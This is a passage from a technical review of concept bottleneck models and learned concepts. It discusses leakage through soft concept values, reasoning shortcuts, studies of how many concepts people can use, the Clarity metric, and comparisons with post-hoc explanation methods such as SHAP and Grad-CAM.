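Measuring leakage in learned concepts is difficult because there is no true value to compare with until someone decides what the concept means. A low score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four types of model trained on discovered concepts. A standard concept bottleneck model had a task leakage of 0.052, while a model called ECBM had 0.002. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its low score is not evidence that its explanations are good.

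### Hard and soft concepts compared

If graded values carry the hidden information, reducing them to true or false ("hard" concepts) should remove much of it. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with meaningless concepts. Each concept was true for images on one side of a random boundary through the space of possible images. The task was to classify images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 as odd or even.

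| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard (%) | Accuracy, soft (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 2 | 65.3 | 71.6 |
| 5 | 72.2 | 80.6 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 50 | 78.2 | 89.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

Hard concepts carried less information at every list length, and the gap widened as the list grew. But ten meaningless ticks still gave 73% accuracy. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ticks mean anything, especially in a model with hundreds of them, such as ICBM.

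*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) presents cases in which the concept should be useless. In the simplest case, points form four clusters at heights of about −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is "above zero", and the answers for the four clusters are 0, 1, 0 and 1. Knowing only whether a point is above zero doesn't help predict the answer. But the soft concept's value is very low, fairly low, fairly high or very high, which identifies the cluster and therefore the answer.

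The table shows accuracy in percent. For the middle column, Lockhart and colleagues switched off random parts of the network many times, recorded its true-or-false output each time, and averaged the results.

| Task | Hard | Average of hard verdicts | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept unrelated to the answer | 49.5 | 49.7 | 85.6 |
| Concept always false | 47.4 | 48.7 | 98.1 |
| Concept slightly ambiguous for one answer | 48.6 | 59.5 | 99.5 |
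| Concept impossible to determine for one answer | 51.9 | 95.2 | 99.7 |
| Odd or even, concepts "3" and "4", neither present | 50.5 | 50.2 | 67.3 |
| Odd or even, concepts "3" and "4", all digits present | 59.6 | 59.8 | 64.2 |

With hard concepts, accuracy was close to guessing in the first two rows, as it should be. In the last row, it was close to 60%, the highest accuracy that knowing about 3s and 4s allows. Hard concepts lost accuracy in the fourth row, where being unsure about the concept is a real clue to the answer that a single tick can't express. Averaging hard verdicts restored most of this lost accuracy without adding any in the first row, but a head that uses such averages no longer works from ticks alone.

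The results are less clear-cut with real photographs and human concept labels. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) compared hard and soft concepts on the bird dataset. When the extractor and head were trained together, accuracy was 70.8% with soft concepts and 65.0% with hard ones. When they were trained separately, it was 63.9% with soft concepts and 64.4% with hard ones. A head trained separately learns from the human labels, so it cannot learn to use extra detail in the extractor's values. The soft concepts' advantage on birds therefore probably came from leakage. On animal photographs, however, accuracy was about two points higher with soft concepts under both kinds of training.

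Galliamov and colleagues also scored how much each concept revealed about the others beyond what the true labels would. With joint training, the scores were 4.3 for hard concepts and 4.7 for soft ones, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Removing the most useful half of the concepts had a much larger effect than the choice between hard and soft values, raising the scores to 15.7 and 16.3.

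A common recommendation is to train the two parts separately with hard concepts, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that this lowers accuracy because the parts can't adapt to each other. Separate training isn't an option for learned concepts, which have no labels for training the head.

### Penalizing everything except the concept

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the usual training objective. That objective requires each concept's value to be enough to predict the concept's label, but it doesn't prevent the value from containing other information. In the worst case, one value could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

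Their solution, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a term that tries to predict the value from the label. For a binary concept, the target is 3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false, and the penalty is proportional to

(value − target)².

If two yellow-headed species have values of 2 and 4, both get the same penalty. They avoid it only if both values become 3, which no longer distinguishes the species. Training also adds random noise to every value, which obscures small differences.

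To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties of the images off the concept list. They then calculated what percentage of the uncertainty about these properties the concept values removed, beyond what the true concepts already revealed.

| Images | Leakage, no penalty | Leakage, weak penalty | Leakage, strong penalty | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, weak penalty | Accuracy, strong penalty |
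|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on a robot arm | 28.1 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 92.7 | 24.9 |
| Artificial 3D scenes | 18.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Animals | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 88.7 |

The strong penalty removed all measured leakage on the two simplest datasets, and accuracy fell sharply because the listed concepts contain little information about the answer. Almudévar and colleagues consider this a success, since the earlier accuracy had come from information outside the concepts. On CIFAR-10, the penalty barely reduced leakage.

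The measure also missed some leakage in the 3D scenes. With the weak penalty, measured leakage was only 2.5%, yet the model named every object's shape correctly, when the true concepts seem to allow only about 30% accuracy. The concept values must have encoded the shape itself, but the measure covered only the colours of the floor and walls.

A more basic limitation of the penalty is that learned concepts have no labels, so nobody can say whether the target for a given image should be 3 or −3. A version without labels could push each value towards the nearer target, much like BotCL's term for binary values. That would remove the third decimal from "has a yellow head", but it would leave the bird code intact because its digits are already binary.

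Espinosa Zarlenga disputes that leakage is always a fault. If the list of concepts is incomplete, a leak-free model has to be inaccurate. With only 22 labelled concepts for the birds, such a model reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 additional unlabelled values reached 73.3%. Its training also rewarded correct predictions when the 22 concepts were set to their true values. This model detected the concepts about as well as the leak-free model. For a typical species, 4.3 of its five largest weights belonged to the same concepts as in the leak-free model, close to the overlap of 4.5 between two leak-free models.

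This is good evidence that a leaky model can still use its named concepts sensibly. But the 500 unlabelled values raised accuracy by 26 points while rarely having any of the five largest weights, so the gain must have come from many small contributions. Adding unlabelled values like these to a checklist would remove its main advantage, because the ticks would no longer account for the prediction.

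### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Removing leakage doesn't guarantee that a model learns the right concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. This rule is a checklist with M = 2 and T = 1. The "red light" concept can respond to pedestrians too, and the car will still stop whenever it should. The error becomes dangerous under a new rule that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians.

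A slightly larger checklist can allow many shortcuts. Suppose the answer is "yes" if at least two of three facts, A, B and C, are true. The facts can form eight patterns, four for each answer. An extractor that receives the whole input can turn each "yes" pattern into any of the four patterns with two or more ticks, and each "no" pattern into any of the other four. That makes 4^8 = 65,536 assignments with perfect predictions. Each concept stands for a different fact in only six of them.

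Separate inputs help greatly in this case. If each extractor receives only its own fact, it can only copy the fact, reverse it, always answer true, or always answer false. Three extractors therefore allow 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, and if the training data contain all eight patterns, only the intended combination predicts every answer correctly.

If A and B are always both true or both false in the training data, C never affects the answer, and eight of the 64 combinations fit. In four of them, the extractors copy A and B correctly but can do anything with C, including reversing it. In the other four, only one of A and B has a correct concept, and of the remaining two concepts, one is always true and the other always false. Reversing C causes no errors as long as A and B occur together. But if a patient has A and C but not B, the true count is 2, while the checklist ticks only A and predicts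 "no".

Researchers have tried many remedies, including concept labels, training on several tasks at once, and reconstructing the input from the concepts. Applying these three to the example gives very different results:

| Remedy | Combinations that still fit |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Labels for A | 6 |
| Reconstructing all the facts from the concepts | 2 |
| Labels for C | 1 |
| A second task with the same concepts and T = 1 | 1 |

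Labeling C for just two patients, one with C and one without, solves the problem, while labeling A for any number of patients still leaves six possibilities. Reconstruction can't distinguish C from its reverse because both contain the same information. The second task works because C now decides the answer whenever A and B are false.

Real extractors have far more than four options, so a few labels determine much less than they do here. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) also discusses the limits of reconstruction and concept labels. Marconato and colleagues conclude that no known remedy is effective without a significant labelling effort. Training several models can at least reveal the problem. If C's concept is reversed in one run and constant in another, the data don't determine its meaning.

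The literature on shortcuts mostly assumes that people have named the concepts and fixed the rule in advance. ProbChecklist's concepts start without names, and spare concepts create new ways for shortcuts to arise. With two concepts per fact and T = 4, both concepts in each pair can copy their fact. Another checklist can have one correct concept per fact, while two of the other three concepts are always true and the third is always false. Both checklists make the same predictions, but half of the items on the second are meaningless.

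### Which part of the image a concept uses

Even when people supply the labels, a concept can respond to the wrong part of an image. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* using pictures of three playing cards. The task was to name the poker hand, and each concept was a particular card, such as the four of clubs. The researchers passed each concept's score back through the network, divided it among the pixels, and checked how much was assigned to the right card.

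When the cards appeared in many combinations, most concepts had 70 to 80% of their positive relevance on the right card. An ordinary network trained without concept labels had 30 to 40%, about what an even spread over three cards would give.

Furby and colleagues then made a version in which each type of hand always consisted of the same three cards. The two and four of hearts, for example, appeared only together, in the straight flush. For most concepts, little of the relevance now fell on the right card. Yet the model recognized 99.99% of the concepts correctly, slightly more than in the other versions. When two cards always appeared together, the model could identify both from either one.

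Chest x-rays gave weaker results. Furby and colleagues compared labels given to each x-ray individually with labels shared by all x-rays of a class. With individual labels, the model used visibly different regions for different concepts, whereas with class labels it used similar regions for all of them. But even for the best concepts, just under 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the areas that radiologists had outlined, and for some concepts, such as lung opacity, the class labels did better. Many of the individual labels were also unreliable, because software had extracted them from written reports and the researchers counted uncertain findings as present.

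They advise labeling each image separately, marking a concept as present only if it is visible, and varying which concepts occur together. Learned concepts have no labels to improve, but the last suggestion still applies. It matters especially for ICBM's class-specific concepts, because each can depend on any part of the bird that helps identify the species, even if the concept's name suggests a different part.

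### How far penalties and tests go

Penalties for overlap between concepts can prevent plain copying, but they can't detect an arbitrary code. The digits of the bird code are nearly independent, so they would pass most tests for overlap. Mahinpei and colleagues also tested concept whitening, a method that removes correlations between concepts. They could still predict each of three concepts from the part of the network reserved for another, partly because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

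Galliamov and colleagues instead penalized the total information that concepts carry about the input. For soft concepts with joint training, this cut the leakage score on birds from 4.7 to 2.0 and raised accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7%. Their method still relied on human labels to define each concept.

Another way to test a concept is to switch it on or off and observe the output. In a checklist, this provides no evidence about whether the concept's name is accurate, because every tick has the same effect on the count.

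Replacing wrong concept values with the true ones is more informative, because the predictions should improve. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) did this on the bird dataset, using models with 50 labelled concepts and some unlabelled values. The training that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends made the models slightly better once all 50 concepts were correct. But when Verghese and colleagues corrected the concepts one at a time in random orders, 91.2% of the sequences at some point gave worse results than no correction. A new training term, which penalizes any single correction that makes the prediction worse, reduced this to 51.4% and made the remaining harm much smaller, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

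A temporary setback doesn't prove that a concept has a hidden meaning, because it can happen even in a perfect checklist with T = 2. Suppose the true ticks are 1, 1, 0 and the extractor produces 1, 0, 1. The two mistakes cancel out, so the prediction is still "yes", which is correct. Removing the false third tick changes the prediction to "no", which is wrong, and adding the missing second tick changes it back to "yes".

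The most direct test changes the input instead of the concept. If a tick means "yellow head", recolouring the head should remove it, but recolouring a wing should not. MAIA runs such experiments before naming AnyBottle's concepts, though some of its names were still wrong. These edits would expose both tricks described above. If the ticks are digits of a species code, recolouring the head could make the bird look like another species and change several ticks at once. In a checklist whose concepts are copies of each other, any edit that removed one tick would remove them all.

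## How many concepts people can use

For a limit based on what people can handle, later papers cite a study that recommended using no more than 32 concepts. AgentScore's limit of six rules and ProbChecklist's accuracy at different lengths don't show how well people cope with longer lists.

### The study behind the limit of 32

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict the output of a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Participants chose among only four scenes at a time, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

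In three of the four conditions, participants saw a photograph next to a list of 8, 16 or 32 named concepts, such as "wall", "sky" and "person", and ticked the ones they could see. The page also showed a formula for each of the four scenes, which calculated a score by adding the weights of the ticked concepts to a constant. In the example from the instructions, the weights for "golf course" are 2.61 for grass, 1.85 for sky and −1.94 for a building, and the constant is 3.71. A photograph with grass, sky and nothing else on the list scores 2.61 + 1.85 + 3.71 = 8.17. The scores changed as participants ticked concepts. They then chose the scene they thought the network would predict.

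The fourth condition had no concepts. Participants saw ten example photographs for each scene, all of which the network had assigned to that scene, and chose the scene that seemed to fit the new photograph.

Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the formulas, given correct ticks, produced the same answer as the network. Someone who recognized every concept would therefore have predicted the network's answer every time. Each participant judged ten photographs, except in the 32-concept condition. Judging ten took too long there, so twice as many people judged five each.

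| Explanation | Participants | Concepts recognized (%) | Network's output predicted (%) | Median time per photograph (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7 | 64.8 | 17.4 |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 27.5 |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8 | 63.6 | 46.2 |
| Example photographs | 25 | – | 60.0 | 11.6 |

The third column shows what share of the concepts present in a photograph participants ticked. This share fell by 15 points between the shortest and longest lists, perhaps partly because participants rushed. They spent about 2.2 seconds per concept with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. The longer lists also contained different concepts. One list of 32 included "ashcan", "pedestal" and "trade name", which are probably harder to spot than a wall or the sky, so the study can't fully separate the effects of length and difficulty.

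Longer lists hardly affected how well participants predicted the network's output. But for the concept conditions, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated this figure from the scene with the highest score given each participant's ticks, rather than the scene the participant chose. The figure therefore measures whether people recognized the concepts that mattered, and provides little evidence about whether they understood the formulas. The evidence that 8 concepts worked better than example photographs is also weak, because scores varied so much between participants that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about half the time.

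### Where the number 32 comes from

In the second part of the study, participants chose their preferred explanation length. A bar chart showed them that longer explanations matched the network's predictions more often. The most popular limit was 16 concepts, chosen by 33% of participants, followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64, which leaves 12% for the shortest option, 4 concepts.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend keeping explanations under 32 concepts because few participants wanted more, and because participants recognized concepts less accurately and more slowly as lists grew. But they did not test recognition with 64 concepts, and nothing in their results changes sharply at 32. The participants' preferences could also support a limit of 16, since 73% wanted no more than that.

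*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) interprets these numbers as showing that 8 concepts is the best length for human accuracy, and reports that most of its own explanations are no longer than that. But 8 was the shortest list tested in the recognition task, and people predicted the network's output with only 1.2 points higher accuracy using 8 concepts than using 32.

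The limit may be too high for learned concepts. Everyone in the study knew what "sky" meant, but readers of a learned checklist have to work out what each concept means. BotCL's user studies gave very different results on how often people can do this. However, counting ticks is easier than adding positive and negative weights, so people might be able to use a few more concepts in a checklist than in these formulas.

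The participants also decided which concepts were true, as the extractor normally does, so their results are most useful for measuring how well people can check a model's ticks. Suppose a photograph has exactly three true concepts and T = 3. If a person recognizes each concept with a probability of 71.7%, independently of the others, the chance of finding all three is 0.717³, or 37%. At the recognition rate for 32 concepts, it is 18%. So even with named concepts, a person who disagrees with a checklist will often be wrong.

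### Concepts that are harder to detect than the answer

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the usual assumption that a model finds simple things first and uses them to reach the answer. They trained a simple detector for each concept on the features of a pretrained network and scored the detectors with normalized average precision. This score is high when the images that contain a concept come near the top of the detector's ranking, and it adjusts for some concepts being more common than others. Guessing would score less than 1%.

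The median score was 7.6% for scene concepts and 37.5% for scenes. For the bird photographs, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. Toilets, showers and bathtubs are among the most important concepts in the explanation of "bathroom". The score was 43.3% for bathrooms, 39.9% for toilets, 18.8% for showers and 11.1% for bathtubs. The network therefore probably does not recognize a bathroom by first finding a bathtub.

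The comparison favors the scene classes because their scores came from a network trained to recognize scenes. The concept detectors were linear models on general-purpose features, and a concept needed only slightly more than ten positive examples to be included. Better training would probably raise the concept scores, but it might not close such large gaps.

Concepts that are hard to extract cause a checklist to make errors that a direct classifier could avoid. Suppose a checklist has M = 3 and T = 2, an input has exactly two true concepts, and the extractor gets each concept right 80% of the time. The extractor finds both true concepts with probability 0.64. It can also find only one and wrongly tick the third concept, which adds 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.064. The checklist is therefore right about 70% of the time, less often than the extractor is on a single concept.

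Training on the final answer can avoid these errors because the model can learn concepts that are easier to detect. But the easiest thing to detect may be the answer itself, which makes names for hard-to-detect concepts less reliable. If someone names a learned concept "bathtub", and bathtubs are much harder to detect than bathrooms, the model may well be detecting the whole room instead.

### Clarity: counting whether the concepts are right

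A short list is of little use if the concepts on it are wrong. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, combine three quantities, each between 0 and 1:

- sparsity, the share of the model's concepts that it does not use for a given image;
- precision, the share of the concepts it does use that are present in the image according to human labels;
- accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly.

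Clarity is the harmonic mean of the three:

Clarity = 3 ÷ (1 ÷ sparsity + 1 ÷ precision + 1 ÷ accuracy).

A harmonic mean is low if any one value is low. For example, one bird model had a sparsity of 0.84, an accuracy of 0.83 and a precision of 0.15. The ordinary average of these is 0.61, but the model's Clarity, which is their harmonic mean, is 0.33.

All the models in the table could use 312 bird attributes. Some scored them with detectors trained on human labels, and others with CLIP, using only the attributes' names. The numbers of concepts used are calculated from the reported sparsity.

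| Scores from | How the model selects concepts | Concepts used per image | Really present (%) | Accuracy (%) | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detectors | on/off indicators | 11 | 54 | 77.5 | 0.72 |
| Trained detectors | 32 strongest | 32 | 55 | 60.7 | 0.57 |
| CLIP | on/off indicators | 14 | 18 | 76.4 | 0.38 |
| CLIP | penalty on the number in use | 51 | 15 | 83.2 | 0.33 |

Limiting the number of concepts would not have shown whether a model's concepts were correct. The two models with on/off indicators had lists of similar length and almost the same accuracy, but more than half of the concepts were correct in one and fewer than a fifth in the other. The most accurate model in the table relied mostly on concepts that were not in the photograph.

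Panousis and Marcos tested whether Clarity matches human judgment by showing 50 people 30 photographs each, along with the concepts a model had used and how much each concept had contributed. Participants rated how likely the model was to be right, from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"), and each model's average rating was its trust score. Across eight models, trust scores had a correlation of 0.97 with Clarity, 0.94 with precision alone, 0.63 with sparsity and −0.47 with accuracy.

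Eight models are too few to show that Clarity is better than precision. They also fell into two groups, with average trust scores of 0.79 for models with trained detectors and −0.03 for models with CLIP, so any measure that separates the groups will correlate strongly with trust. Leaving sparsity out of the formula gave the same correlation, so the number of concepts added nothing to the prediction of trust here.

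The study measured whether people believed a model's predictions, so a high trust score doesn't show that they could tell its correct predictions from its mistakes. If anything, people trusted the more accurate models less. They may reasonably distrust a model that lists an orange bill for a bird whose bill is black, even if it names the species correctly.

Clarity can't yet score a checklist of learned concepts, because precision requires human labels for what is in each image. Panousis and Marcos suggest substitutes, including tests that edit the image.

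### Do six concepts help people decide?

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, measured whether people make better decisions when they can see a model's concepts. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart. Bogani and colleagues limited the model to six named concepts for each task, partly because of Ramaswamy and colleagues' findings. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the sparrow concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat".

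Each participant judged ten items without learning whether their answers were right. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight and wrong about two. They assigned each participant one of four kinds of help.

| Help from the model | Correct on emails (%) | Correct on sparrows (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Its answer | 81 | 79 |
| Its answer and concepts | 83 | 82 |
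| Its answer and concepts that the participant could change | 83 | 83 |

On emails, people did reliably better with any of the three kinds of help than with none, but the three kinds did not differ reliably from one another. On sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did reliably better than the group without help, and their lead over the group that saw only the answer could have been due to chance. The comparisons with the unaided group are less certain for sparrows because the researchers excluded 38% of recruits, most of them from that group.

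Concepts should be most useful when the model is wrong, because a reader can notice the mistaken tick. The email results provide some evidence of this. When the model gave the wrong answer, people who saw fixed concepts were right in 68% of their judgments, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

People in the last group could switch a concept on or off and see whether the model's answer changed. On sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts that disagreed with the labels and only 5% of those that agreed, compared with 22% and 9% on emails. An email concept such as "time pressure" is more open to interpretation than a sparrow concept such as a striped chest, and two of the researchers who labelled the concepts independently agreed on 74% for the emails and 90% for the sparrows.

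About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Without these people, the group's accuracy on sparrows was 86%, reliably better than with the answer alone. This may be because people who experiment are more motivated, although Bogani and colleagues point out that leaving out those who never changed a concept made no such difference on emails.

Bogani and colleagues' interface also hid the model's graded values and showed each concept only as on or off, so the same six boxes could lead to different answers. The instructions warned participants about this. A checklist's concepts are only ever true or false, which should make its behavior easier to learn, but the study did not test one. It also did not vary the number of concepts, so the results show that six can help but not the most that people can use.

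Earlier evidence was more limited. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), by Furby and colleagues, tested people without specialist knowledge on a blackjack task, with 13 participants per condition. Participants generally understood the model's outputs, but explanations only slightly changed how well they felt they understood what caused its decisions.

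### Concepts held, true and shown

A limit on the number of concepts could refer to three different numbers:

- the concepts the model holds, which is M for a checklist;
- the concepts that are true for one input, which are its ticks;
- the concepts shown to the reader.

In the sparrow study, the model had six concepts and participants saw all six, whether they were true or not. A model can also have far more concepts than people see. The ImageNet model from Schrodi and colleagues had 3,000 concepts, but showing only the five that contributed most to a prediction would be far below the limit of 32.

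Suppose two checklists both predict that a photograph of a hawk shows a bird of prey. The first has 20 broad concepts, such as "brown feathers", many of which are true of any bird. The second has 200 narrow concepts, such as "hooked yellow bill", few of which are true of any one photograph.

| | Broad checklist | Narrow checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts held (M) | 20 | 200 |
| Ticks required (T) | 9 | 3 |
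| Concepts true for the hawk | 12 | 4 |
| Concepts that are enough to establish "yes" | 9 | 3 |
| Concepts that are enough to establish "no" | 12 | 198 |

The larger model gives a shorter explanation. Its complete list of ticks for the hawk has 4 items instead of 12, and any 3 of them are enough.

To be certain of a "no", however, a reader has to know that at least M − T + 1 concepts are false, since the other T − 1 can't reach the threshold even if they are all true. That is 12 concepts for the broad checklist and 198 for the narrow one. A program can still report that "only one of 200 concepts is true, and three are required", but a reader who wants to check this has to confirm that the other 199 are absent.

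Showing only some of the ticks also lets the program choose which ones people see. There are 220 ways to pick 9 of the hawk's 12 ticks on the broad checklist, and all of them justify the same prediction. If the program always picks the most convincing ticks, people may never see a doubtful one.

Measures of explanation length differ in what they count. *VLG-CBM* (2024) averages the number of concepts a model uses to predict a class, while De Santis and colleagues, in their 2026 work on mechanistic explanations, count the concepts that contribute to each decision. Meaningless concepts are less useful to a model when it can use only a few. In the *VLG-CBM* experiments, the accuracy of a model with random concepts dropped quickly as the number of concepts per class fell.

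Neither measure limits the total number of concepts in the model. If a model uses five concepts for each of 200 species and no two species share any, it has 1,000 concepts in total. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024), an earlier version of the work by Schrodi and colleagues, found that giving each class only a few non-zero weights barely reduced the total number of concepts used across all classes.

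Sparsity, as Clarity defines it, can favor a longer explanation. A model that uses 5 of its 20 concepts has a sparsity of 0.75, while one that uses 100 of its 2,000 has a sparsity of 0.95. The second model scores better on this part of the measure, although its explanation is 20 times as long.

The total number of concepts matters most to whoever has to work out what they mean. The narrow checklist has four ticks for the hawk, but it may have four different ones for the next photograph. Someone has to examine all 200 concepts before anyone relies on these explanations, including concepts that are rarely true and so have few examples to learn from.

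## How checklists compare with post-hoc explanations

A hospital with an accurate classifier may not want to replace it with a checklist. Post-hoc methods leave the classifier unchanged, so they can't reduce its accuracy, but their explanations may not match how the classifier reached its prediction.

### Four methods and what they return

LIME makes many altered copies of one input, for example by blanking out different patches of a photograph, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to these outputs, giving more influence to copies more like the original. A patch with a large positive weight supports the prediction.

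SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff among players. Here, the players are the input's features. They are added one at a time to a baseline, and each is credited with the change in output when it is added. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. The values add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output.

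Grad-CAM uses the feature maps in a late layer of a convolutional network. Each map is a coarse grid of values for one pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how quickly the class score rises with each value in a map and uses the average as that map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. If two maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a square with values of 2 and 1 gets 0.8, while a square with values of 0 and 3 gets 0. Stretching the resulting grid over the photograph produces a heat map.

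To create a concept activation vector, a user supplies examples, such as images with stripes and images without. A linear classifier learns to separate the network's internal activity on the two groups, which gives a "stripes" direction. A method called TCAV then measures the sensitivity of a class score, meaning how quickly the score rises as the activity moves in that direction. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes this as a directional derivative. If the gradient of the "zebra" score is (2, −1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. TCAV reports the share of zebra images with a positive sensitivity.

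| Method | Access it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | the model's outputs | a weight for each feature or patch of one input |
| SHAP | the model's outputs | a share of one prediction for each feature |
| Grad-CAM | feature maps and gradients | a heat map for one image and class |
| Concept activation vectors, with TCAV | internal activity, gradients and examples of the concept | a score for a concept and a class |

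LIME and SHAP work with almost any model, but *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) calls both fragile. It cites 2020 attacks by Slack and colleagues that made both methods produce arbitrary explanations. In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that explanations of single predictions depend on which nearby inputs the method examines.

### Shapley values for a checklist

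A checklist is a useful test of Shapley values because the correct explanation is already known. In an example with M = 3 and T = 2, a "yes" counts as 1, a "no" counts as 0, and the baseline is an empty checklist.

If only the first two concepts are true, the answer changes to "yes" when the later of the two is added. Each is the later one in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2, and the false concept gets 0. If all three concepts are true, each is added second in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3.

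Removing one tick reverses the prediction when there are two ticks, but not when there are three. Readers can see this from the count, because three ticks are one more than the checklist requires, but not from the scores of 1/3. Whenever k ticks reach the threshold T, each gets a score of 1/k, whatever T is. Three ticks therefore get 1/3 each whether T is 1, 2 or 3, although reversing the prediction requires removing three, two or one of them respectively. If the count is below T, every score is 0, even when one more tick would be enough to reach it.

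Simpler scoring rules have other problems. Kůr and colleagues discuss occlusion, which removes one concept and measures the change, and insertion, which can be applied here by adding one concept to the empty checklist.

| True concepts | Occlusion, each tick | Insertion, each tick | Shapley value, each tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

Kůr and colleagues prove that occlusion and insertion agree when the output is a weighted sum of the concepts plus a constant. A checklist does not meet this condition because it applies a threshold.

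The Shapley values also depend on the baseline. SHAP often uses a sample of typical inputs instead of an empty one. If each concept is independently true in half of that sample, the average output is 0.5. With two ticks, the scores become 1/3, 1/3 and −1/6, and with three they become 1/6 each. A tick with a score of 1/3 may therefore be essential or not, depending on the baseline.

Some post-hoc methods can recover what the scores leave out. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* introduces algorithms that erase concepts from a network and list the smallest sets that affect its output. If a checklist requires T = 2 ticks for a "yes" and an input has three, any two are enough for the "yes", and reversing it requires removing any two. If the input has only two ticks, both are necessary, so removing either one reverses the answer. These lists contain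 the same information as the count, but the number of sets can grow quickly with the number of concepts.

### Learned concepts against LIME and Grad-CAM

Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, compared learned concepts with heat maps on four image datasets. Their network has a shared feature extractor followed by two branches:

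- an ordinary classifier, which makes the prediction;
- a layer that computes the concepts, followed by a layer that predicts the class from those concepts.

The model is further from a checklist than BotCL is, because its concepts are graded and the network doesn't use them to make its prediction. Training penalizes disagreement between the two branches and requires a decoder to redraw the image from the concepts. Without the decoder, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was slightly higher, but the images with the highest values for a concept no longer had an obvious property in common.

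Sarkar and colleagues define faithfulness as how often the concepts alone predict the correct class. For LIME and Grad-CAM, they modified each image according to its explanation and passed it through the network. All figures in the table except the number of concepts are percentages. "Agreement" is how often the two branches choose the same class, and the last three columns give faithfulness. The models in the table had no concept labels.

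| Images | Concepts | Network accuracy | Agreement | Learned concepts | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.7 | 99.1 | 90.9 | 76.9 | 34.2 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 65.1 | 90.2 | 59.7 | 47.5 | 29.4 |
| Animals, 50 classes | 85 | 81.0 | 97.8 | 79.3 | 75.0 | 46.2 |
| Birds, 200 species | 312 | 63.1 | 97.5 | 61.5 | 43.5 | 27.7 |

The learned concepts scored 4 to 18 points higher than Grad-CAM and 30 to 57 points higher than LIME. Another table lists the ImageNet figure for concepts as 58.7%. For one in ten ImageNet images, however, the branches gave different answers, so the concepts support a different answer from the network's.

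Sarkar and colleagues also trained models with 5 and 15 concepts on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 91.5% with 5, 91.7% with 10 and 91.6% with 15. These figures come from the branch that doesn't use the concepts, so they are weak evidence of how many concepts are enough. The concepts changed more than the accuracy did. The model with 5 missed several kinds of object. Only the model with 15 had a concept for deer, but it also had two concepts each for horses, trucks and cars.

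### Whether the comparison is fair

Sarkar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the concepts. LIME and Grad-CAM only mark parts of an image, so testing them required the network to classify modified images unlike its training images. A low score could mean that the explanation marked the wrong region, or that the network performs poorly on modified images. The score also depends on how much of each image remains, which the paper does not specify.

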